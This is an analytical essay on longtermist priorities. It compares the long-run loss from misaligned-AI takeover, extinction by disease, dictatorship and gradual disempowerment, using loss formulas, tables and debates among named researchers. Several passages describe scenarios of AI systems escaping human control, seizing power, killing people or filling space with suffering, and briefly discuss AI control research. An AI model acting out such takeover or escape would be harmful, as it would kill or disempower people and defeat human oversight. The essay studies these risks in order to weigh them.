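Christiano asked in 2018 when it would be acceptable to hand the universe to an unaligned AI. He suggested that such an AI could be valuable even by human standards, an idea that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* takes up. He distinguished this kind of value from whether the AI deserves moral concern. We might owe a conscious AI decent treatment without having any reason to let it decide what happens to the universe.

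Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction would leave nothing of value, the future under a good successor has to be worth at least 90 per cent as much as the future under an aligned AI. It has to be worth even more if aliens would make good use of the space we left empty. The AIs in the takeovers Greenblatt has in mind would fail this test by a wide margin.

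People who expect to be happy with whatever AI does often compare AI to humanity's children. Christiano thinks a corporation is an equally accurate comparison, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise profit. He also worries that developers will be able to make AI seem sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo could seem more human than people do, and anyone who objected to giving it power would then look like a moral monster.

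But he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose people simulated evolution until it produced a civilisation, then gave it control of the real world. If the civilisation was as likely to turn out well as ours was, the golden rule would favour trusting it, since we would want another civilisation to do the same for us. People could first test whether it would be equally generous to others, so that selfish civilisations couldn't take advantage.

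Christiano accepts that this plan is hopelessly impractical. A commenter added that predicting how simulated aliens would behave might be as hard as aligning AI. Still, the thought experiment shows that an AI could be a good successor even if nobody gave it human goals.

Christiano guessed that if alignment failed, the AI's own flourishing might recover about 25 per cent of the value that people would otherwise lose. He said more thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. Greenblatt's range is similar, but he largely agrees with Christiano's essay, so the two estimates are not independent. Even if people knew how to build a good successor, Christiano would prefer aligned AI because it would let them keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

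### Whether aliens would be kinder or crueller

Aliens might end up with values like ours because they faced similar problems. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) applies a similar idea to advanced AIs. Once an AI has plenty of a resource, a little more is worth almost nothing to it, so it loses little by giving or trading the extra away. This could encourage cooperation between equals, but it gives much less protection to beings with nothing to offer in return. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible, since that AI would value each additional one as much as the first.

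Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, thinks that humans seem unusually compassionate and that a randomly chosen species would probably care more about something other than compassion. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes his suggestion that a civilisation descended from bonobos might be kinder than ours, but one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales might be much less kind.

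Someone suggested to Tomasik that any species able to colonise space would have to be good at cooperating. He replied that it could also keep order through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to its own group that didn't extend to outsiders.

Human history doesn't settle the matter, and as Anthony DiGiovanni notes, humans are the only species we know of that might colonise space. He points out that people have gradually extended moral concern beyond their own tribes, and partly to animals. But they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate.

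Riché's similarity hypothesis is that a civilisation from Earth would do about as much good as other expanding civilisations would with the same resources. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, he argues that only a narrow range of creatures is likely to shape such civilisations. The earliest civilisations to expand take most of the space, and he expects the creatures that shape them to be carbon-based, to depend on water and to come from planets that stayed habitable for billions of years. These creatures would probably be large-brained, social land animals that learned easily from one another.

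The competition continues within each species. Riché expects wealthy and technologically advanced societies to build the first expanding civilisation, and a few people within them to have most of the influence. On Earth, these might be the 10 most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power is more widely spread.

These filters select for ability more than kindness. Chimpanzees and bonobos are both intelligent social animals, yet Tomasik would expect very different civilisations from them. Riché argues that we know too little to predict whether aliens would do better or worse than us, so we should begin by assuming that humanity is typical. He doesn't claim that aliens would share our exact values. His assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it reflects our ignorance rather than evidence that civilisations are alike.

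The hypothesis also doesn't mean that misaligned AI would be as good as human control. It compares averages, which include civilisations that lost control to their own AI. Soares guesses that this happens to a third of technologically advanced alien species. Suppose that aliens who keep control achieve 70 per cent of the value of a good human future, and that misaligned AI achieves 20 per cent. The average for alien civilisations would then be 53 per cent. If humanity had an even chance of losing control to AI, its average would be 60 per cent. The averages would be close, but humans who kept control would do much better than the average alien civilisation.

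### If morality depends on human attitudes

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, aliens and AI might discover the same moral truths as us, much as they would discover the same mathematics. That would make their futures more promising, but only if they also wanted to act on those truths. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent AI could understand morality perfectly and not care about it.

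Anti-realists think morality depends on attitudes, so they have less reason to expect different species to agree. Finnveden suggested in 2019 that this favours humans over aliens, since other humans are more likely to share your values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion. They think that what we would want after long and well-informed reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain.

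Preferring human control could be an excuse for favouring our own species, but someone could also prefer it because they expected humans to treat aliens better than aliens would treat humans. Soares regards concern for all thinking beings as a human value, one that people can act on even if aliens don't return it.

Disagreement among humans makes it harder to hold that slightly wrong values would ruin the future. Even after long reflection, your neighbour might want something quite different from what you want. If you would still be happy for your neighbour's values to shape a galaxy, you must think a future can be good even when the values behind it differ somewhat from yours. It then matters whether the values of an AI that learned from human writing would differ from yours much more than your neighbour's do.

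### Futures worse than emptiness

An empty galaxy contains neither happiness nor suffering. MacAskill pointed out in 2023 that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering, or something that involves a lot of it, would be much worse than one that promotes something valueless. By this standard, an AI that tortured conscious minds would be far worse than one that turned galaxies into paper clips, even if both had killed everyone on Earth.

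Brauner and Grosse-Holz think few AIs or aliens would want the exact opposite of what we want. There are so many possible goals that one picked at random would probably have nothing to do with human happiness or misery. Soares likewise sees almost no chance that someone will deliberately make the future as bad as possible.

But suffering could be a side effect of an AI's other goals. Factory farms make animals suffer, even though people created them only to get cheap meat. An AI might create huge numbers of working minds and find that pain was an efficient way to control them. Animals evolved to feel pain because it guides their behaviour, so it might work for machines too. An AI with no concern for its workers would have no reason to look for a kinder but less efficient method.

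A nearly aligned AI could be more dangerous in this way than one with completely alien goals. In the discussion of *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value*, one participant worried about an AI that understood human values well enough to keep people alive but left out something essential to a good life. An AI whose only goal was to make paper clips would have little reason to keep any conscious beings. Similarly, Soares expects both the best and the worst non-human futures to come from conscious aliens, because they are more likely to care about the same things we do.

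How bad the average AI takeover would be depends on how much weight we give to suffering. Suppose that 90 per cent of takeovers lead to a future worth nothing, 8 per cent to one with 50 units of happiness, and 2 per cent to one with 100 units of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, the average is +2, slightly better than an empty future, but if suffering counts three times as much, the average is −2, slightly worse.

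Human expansion could fail the same test. A civilisation with 18 times as much happiness as suffering would still be worse than emptiness to someone who thought suffering mattered 20 times as much as happiness. An unconscious AI that filled the same galaxies with paper clips would be better by that standard, since nobody would suffer.

The result also depends on how much each creature's suffering counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people settle space, live much as they do now and take animals with them. When they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, the future was good overall. When they used the square root of that number, it was bad, because small wild animals counted for much more. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about one million, so a human counts as much as 86,000 bees under the first method but only about 300 under the second.

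Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that their model rests on assumptions they have little confidence in. They also point out that even if human expansion would do more harm than good, human extinction might not be an improvement, because whoever settled the galaxies instead might cause even more suffering.

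## What each pathway costs once later civilisations are counted

Suppose that every 100 galaxies contain one advanced civilisation, and that each civilisation could reach its neighbours' galaxies. If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, our neighbours could eventually settle our 100 galaxies and might do something good with them. A misaligned AI that killed everyone could keep other civilisations out and turn the galaxies into something worthless. On this argument, preventing an AI takeover matters more than preventing a pandemic, even though both would kill the same number of people.

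The argument assumes that the AI would expand, that aliens exist and that we would value what they did. None of these assumptions is certain, and how much worse the AI would be depends on how likely each one is.

### A formula for the loss

Let our region be worth 1 if humans, or successors they have chosen, settle it, and 0 if it stays empty. After a catastrophe, an AI might settle the region. If it doesn't, another species from Earth might, and if no such species does, aliens might. The expected loss is then

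loss = 1 − [q × v(AI) + (1 − q) × (r × v(species) + (1 − r) × a × v(aliens))]

where

- q is the chance that an AI settles the region
- r is the chance that another species from Earth does, if no AI does
- a is the chance that aliens do, if neither of the others does
- each v is the value of what that settler does with the region, compared with what humans would do.

All of these are disputed. The parameter *q* depends mainly on the AI's goals, *r* on whether human-like intelligence is a hard step, and *a* on what we can infer from our own existence. The values depend largely on who would be conscious and whether morality depends on human attitudes.

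Consider a disease that kills everyone, spares most other mammals and leaves no working AI, so that q is 0. In Forethought's essay on lasting effects, MacAskill puts r above 50 per cent and a at around 50 per cent. If we use 0.5 for both and assume that any replacement would be as good as humanity,

loss = 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25

This matches MacAskill's own illustration, in which preventing extinction is worth 75 per cent less once we count replacements.

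If a misaligned AI is certain to settle the region and does nothing of value there, the loss is 1, four times as much. If it fills the region with suffering, v(AI) is negative and the loss is greater than 1.

Most of the fourfold difference comes from assuming that other civilisations would do as well as we would. If they would do only half as well, the loss from the disease is 0.625, and the worthless AI is 1.6 times as bad as the disease. If they would create nothing of value, the two catastrophes are equally bad.

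The difference also shrinks if the AI's future has some value. The midpoints of Greenblatt's ranges are 20 per cent for an AI that has seized power and 70 per cent for aliens. If another species from Earth would do as well as aliens, the loss is 0.475 from the disease and 0.8 from the takeover, which is 1.7 times as large.

MacAskill's estimate of r may be too high. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate organised by Tremlett (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said he found it reasonably plausible that a technological culture like ours would be very unlikely to evolve again. If r were 0.1, the loss from the disease would be 0.45, even if any replacement were as good as humanity. Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might therefore be the most important way for intelligent life from Earth to die out.

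### AI that stays at home, and slower losses

Suppose a worthless AI has only a 60 per cent chance of settling the region. If it stays on Earth, it prevents any new intelligent species from emerging there, so r is 0, but aliens still have a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The loss is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the AI instead breaks down and leaves mammals alive, r returns to 0.5 and the loss is 0.7.

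Making expansion less likely narrows the gap between AI takeover and disease, but it can't change which is worse if r and a are the same after both. Takeover is worse whenever the AI would do less good with the region than other civilisations would on average, counting the chance that none would arrive. With MacAskill's figures, and if civilisations as good as ours replaced us, extinction by disease would be worse only if the AI's future were worth more than 75 per cent of ours.

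If human influence fades gradually, people might keep part of an expanding economy. Suppose the economy has an 80 per cent chance of settling the region, and people direct 30 per cent of it as well as they would have directed the whole. If the rest is worthless and r is 0, the loss is

1 − (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.66

If people kept only a comfortable Earth, the loss would be about 0.9.

The formula also works for a dictatorship if q and v(AI) describe the regime instead of an AI. Under the earlier assumptions about a ruler who might step down, the future is worth 28 per cent of the best one, so the loss is 0.72.

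| Catastrophe | Loss if replacements are as good as humans | Loss if they are half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Disease kills everyone but spares other mammals | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Disaster kills most other mammals too, so r is 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Human influence fades and people keep 30 per cent | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Small group rules permanently and expands | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Worthless AI takes over and has a 60 per cent chance of expanding | 0.80 | 0.90 |
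| Worthless AI takes over and is certain to expand | 1 | 1 |

If several AIs escape human control, the expected loss is about the same as if one does, unless some of them use their share well. If they destroy each other while they still need people, the result is closer to the first two rows. A war that leaves survivors causes a much smaller loss. If the survivors have an 80 per cent chance of rebuilding and eventually reaching the stars, and otherwise die out as in the first row, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

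The formula assumes that whoever replaces us gets our whole region, which a late successor might not if aliens were close.

### Taking space from others

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, the essay that reported the 2019 simulation of spreading civilisations, Finnveden asks what our own expansion would take away from others. With two letters changed to avoid confusion with the first formula, the expected value of Earth's future is

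s × p × (v − d × w)

Here s is the amount of space we would get, and p is the chance that life from Earth survives long enough to get it. Each unit of space is worth v if we have it and w if aliens do, and d is the share of our space that aliens would otherwise have settled.

Finnveden uses this to compare two kinds of work. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war raises p, and each unit of p is worth s × (v − d × w), which falls as aliens become more common or more valuable. Aligning AI raises v rather than p, because a misaligned AI would probably colonise space too. Each unit of v is worth s × p, regardless of what aliens would have done.

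In the simulation, d was 0.64. If aliens would use space as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth 36 per cent of what it would be worth if we ignored them. If they would do half as well, it is worth about 70 per cent as much. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, it is worth 1.64 times as much, because our survival would keep them out of some of the space.

If both human and alien expansion would do more harm than good, ours could still be an improvement. With d at 0.64, aliens would have to be more than about 1.6 times as harmful as us. (Finnveden gives 1.4, which fits a share of 70 per cent.)

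Someone who placed no value on alien lives would set w to 0. But under evidential decision theory, even this person might have a reason to leave aliens some room, because choosing to respect other civilisations' aims would be evidence that similar minds elsewhere will respect ours.

The two kinds of work differ less if a misaligned AI would not expand into space. Aligning it would then also increase how much space Earth's civilisation took from alien civilisations, so the existence of aliens would reduce the value of alignment too.

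### The case for moving away from extinction

Riché concludes in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* that if other civilisations would settle most of our region and do about as much good there, people concerned with the long term should give less priority to preventing extinction by nuclear war or disease. They should instead try to ensure that any civilisation expanding from Earth has aligned AI.

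He estimates that others would recover 84 per cent of the space and guesses, slightly conservatively, that they would do 90 per cent as much good with it. On these figures, they would recover about 75 per cent of the value.

In one of his examples, AI has an even chance of being aligned. Aligned AI always expands, while misaligned AI expands half the time and creates nothing of value. Two-thirds of the expanding civilisations that Earth might produce are therefore aligned, so the average one is worth 0.67. If nothing expanded from Earth, other civilisations would recover three-quarters of that value, or 0.5. The table shows the gain from each change, per unit of probability.

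| Change | Gain if we ignore other civilisations | Gain if we count them |
|---|---|---|
| An average civilisation from Earth expands instead of none | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI stays at home instead of expanding | 0 | 0.5 |
| An aligned AI expands instead of a misaligned one | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows the case for Riché's "Plan B" of training AI not to colonise space. In this example, Plan B is worth half as much as alignment if other civilisations could use the space, and nothing if none could. Riché assumes that aliens fail at alignment as often as we do. If humanity is instead unusually bad at it, leaving the space to others would be worth more.

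Riché's reasoning also suggests that AI control, research on stopping misaligned AI from doing damage, could leave less room for other civilisations. An AI might become able to kill everyone before it could survive alone, and if it did so, it would die out without expanding. If people stopped these weaker systems but never solved alignment, a later AI might take over and expand. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such research harmful overall.

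The table shows gains for equal changes in probability, but those changes may not be equally hard to achieve. In this example, the gain from preventing pandemics is about a sixth of the gain from aligning AI, so preventing pandemics would be the better choice if it were ten times as easy.

Replacement civilisations are part of the reason MacAskill favours work on improving the future, but he suggested at the symposium that they would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché agreed that this limit holds unless we learn that civilisations are more common than he estimates or that another species would quickly evolve on Earth.

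They disagreed more about whether to assume that aliens would do as well as us. MacAskill pointed out that if people can make humanity's future better or worse, it is unclear which version we should use to estimate the average alien future. We could instead ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a typical civilisation. Tyler John, who works on AI policy and philanthropy, added that he has some influence over what humans do but none over aliens. Riché replied that his claim is about the average value of each civilisation, not about what anyone can change.

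### Whether we might be alone

Tabarrok (2022) took a similar argument further in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*. He began with a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future.

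Tabarrok argued that finding intelligent aliens nearby would reverse this. If the aliens would fill the galaxy without us, the second war would add little to the long-term loss, and the deaths of the first 99 per cent would matter more than those of the last 1 per cent. He concluded that people should then be more willing to develop technologies that might destroy us or bring about a utopia, such as AI and biotechnology.

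That conclusion doesn't hold for AI that expands. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that a misaligned superintelligence would endanger the aliens too. In the loss formula, if an AI is certain to settle our region, the loss is the same however many aliens could have replaced us.

William Kiely, another commenter, objected that even a small share of the future could be enormous. A civilisation with advanced AI could create far more value in our solar system than people now create on Earth. If aliens used all but a millionth of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, humanity's extinction would still leave 20,000 unused.

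The bigger problem for both Riché and Tabarrok is that there may be no aliens to replace us. Ryan Carey, also responding to Tabarrok, put the probability that they exist at 50% or lower. Ord also leans towards thinking we are alone, and work by Sandberg and colleagues on why we see no sign of aliens supports this view.

Even if aliens are as likely as not to replace us, they could make up for far less than half of the expected loss from extinction. Suppose a civilisation from Earth would settle 1,000 units of space in an empty universe, but only 10 in a crowded one, where aliens would settle all 10 if we died out. If the two universes are equally likely, the expected share lost to extinction is 50 per cent. But the expected amount lost is 500 units out of an expected 505, or 99 per cent, because nearly all the space we could settle is in the universe where nobody would replace us.

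This strengthens Ord's position, unless we should also count our copies, meaning other civilisations that will make the same choice as us. If we should, and a crowded universe contains 100 times as many copies, we should give it 100 times the weight, and the expected loss falls back to 50 per cent of the total at stake. Riché's argument therefore depends on both a good chance that aliens exist and a way of making decisions that gives extra weight to crowded universes. People who reject that way of making decisions can reasonably continue to treat extinction as an almost complete loss.

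### Whether avoiding catastrophe should be the only aim

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people trying to do as much good as possible should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a pandemic and an AI takeover are equally bad if both count as existential catastrophes, although the long-term loss from one could be four times the loss from the other.

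*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that avoiding catastrophe shouldn't be the sole priority even for people who care mainly about the long term. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if we avoid one. Subscript 1 means we take the action, and subscript 0 means we don't. The first part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which we avoid one.

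For example, suppose there is a 1 per cent risk that terrorists will kill everyone with advanced biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and authoritarian rule subtracts 0.05. Creating the government would therefore do more harm than good, but Maxipok implies that we should create it. If replacement civilisations reduced the loss from extinction to 0.25, removing the risk would add only 0.0025, and the case for the government would be even weaker.

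The rule would work well if almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. This could be true if any reasonably good civilisation eventually discovered what was best and did it, or if there were a fairly low limit on how good a future can be. Many people would prefer a certain future of a hundred billion happy people to a 0.1 per cent chance of something far better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction.

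*Beyond Existential Risk* finds neither reason strong enough. A dictator might learn what was right and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide space and use it in different ways, which would produce futures of intermediate value. So people could do a great deal of good by spreading power over AI more widely, delaying claims to other star systems or deciding carefully what rights digital minds should have.

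Critics doubt that anyone knows how to do these things well. In *Discussion Thread*, part of the same week of debate as the symposium, several people said improving the future might matter more than preventing extinction but would be much harder. One supporter of preventing extinction challenged others to name a project from 20 years earlier that had aimed to improve the distant future and still mattered. A participant on the other side argued that gradual disempowerment was very important, neglected and hard to prevent, and that alignment good enough to avoid extinction might not prevent gradual disempowerment.

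Mogensen's more general reason for doubt was that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely than extinction", because AI could enforce laws indefinitely and settlers could hold on to star systems. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

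### People alive now

The loss formula leaves out the deaths of people alive today. A disease with a long-run loss of only 0.25 would still kill more than eight billion people. Riché accepts that the near-term reasons for preventing nuclear war and pandemics would remain even if he is right about other civilisations.

Those reasons are strong on their own. MacAskill noted that the American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that everyone in the United States dies would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans alone. Other participants objected that officials designed the figure for much smaller decisions. But preventing extinction could be worth an enormous effort even if the true value were a hundredth as large.

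Counting only people alive now can also reverse the ranking of the catastrophes by severity. A disease that kills everyone is the worst outcome for people alive now. An AI takeover might kill about half of them, by Greenblatt's estimate, and gradual disempowerment might leave them all rich. But in the earlier examples, the disease reduces the value of the long-term future least.

Some people go further and deny that creating happy people is good in itself. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who holds this view, summarises it as "Make people happy, not make happy people". He still gives priority to the long term, because if we don't go extinct, a vast number of future beings could suffer or flourish. Aliens who will exist whatever we do also matter on his view, so it could favour leaving outer space to them.

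Mogensen argued against this view using four possible outcomes. Each number is a person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists. One number is slightly higher than in his version, so that every step of the argument works.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

B and C seem equally good, since each has three people with the same levels of welfare. D has the same people as C and more total welfare, so a utilitarian would call it better than C, and therefore better than B. If B were better than A, D would have to be better than A too. But D only adds a happy person to A, and St Jules would say that is no improvement. He would therefore have to deny that B is better than A, even though B avoids Bob's miserable life and adds two good ones.

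Lukas Gloor, another participant, replied that there may be no single ranking of outcomes that applies to every choice. Whether C is better than D could depend on whether Bob and Cat already exist, and on whether creating nobody is also an option. If so, we can't combine the four comparisons the way Mogensen does.

People can want to prevent extinction without settling this question. John thinks raising the chance of an excellent future by a modest amount could be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction. But in practice he spends more of his resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because he doesn't want to die in his thirties.
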